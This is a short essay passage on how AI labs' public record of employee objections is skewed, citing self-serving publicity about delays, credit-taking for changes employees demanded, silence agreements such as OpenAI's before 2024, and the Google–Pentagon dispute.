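The bias can also run the other way. A lab may publicize a delay that makes it look careful, as Anthropic's spokesperson did when talking to Mills. A lab may also credit its own prudence for a change that a junior employee spent months demanding. The record omits people who never spoke up, as well as former employees who accepted money in return for silence or signed agreements like the ones OpenAI used until 2024.

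Even a complete count of accepted objections would need careful interpretation, because a lab should reject mistaken ones. Several of these disputes also had no correct technical answer. Whether Google should supply the Pentagon depends on how much people trust the US government and how they weigh the dangers of war, so neither the 560 signatures nor Pichai's settles it.
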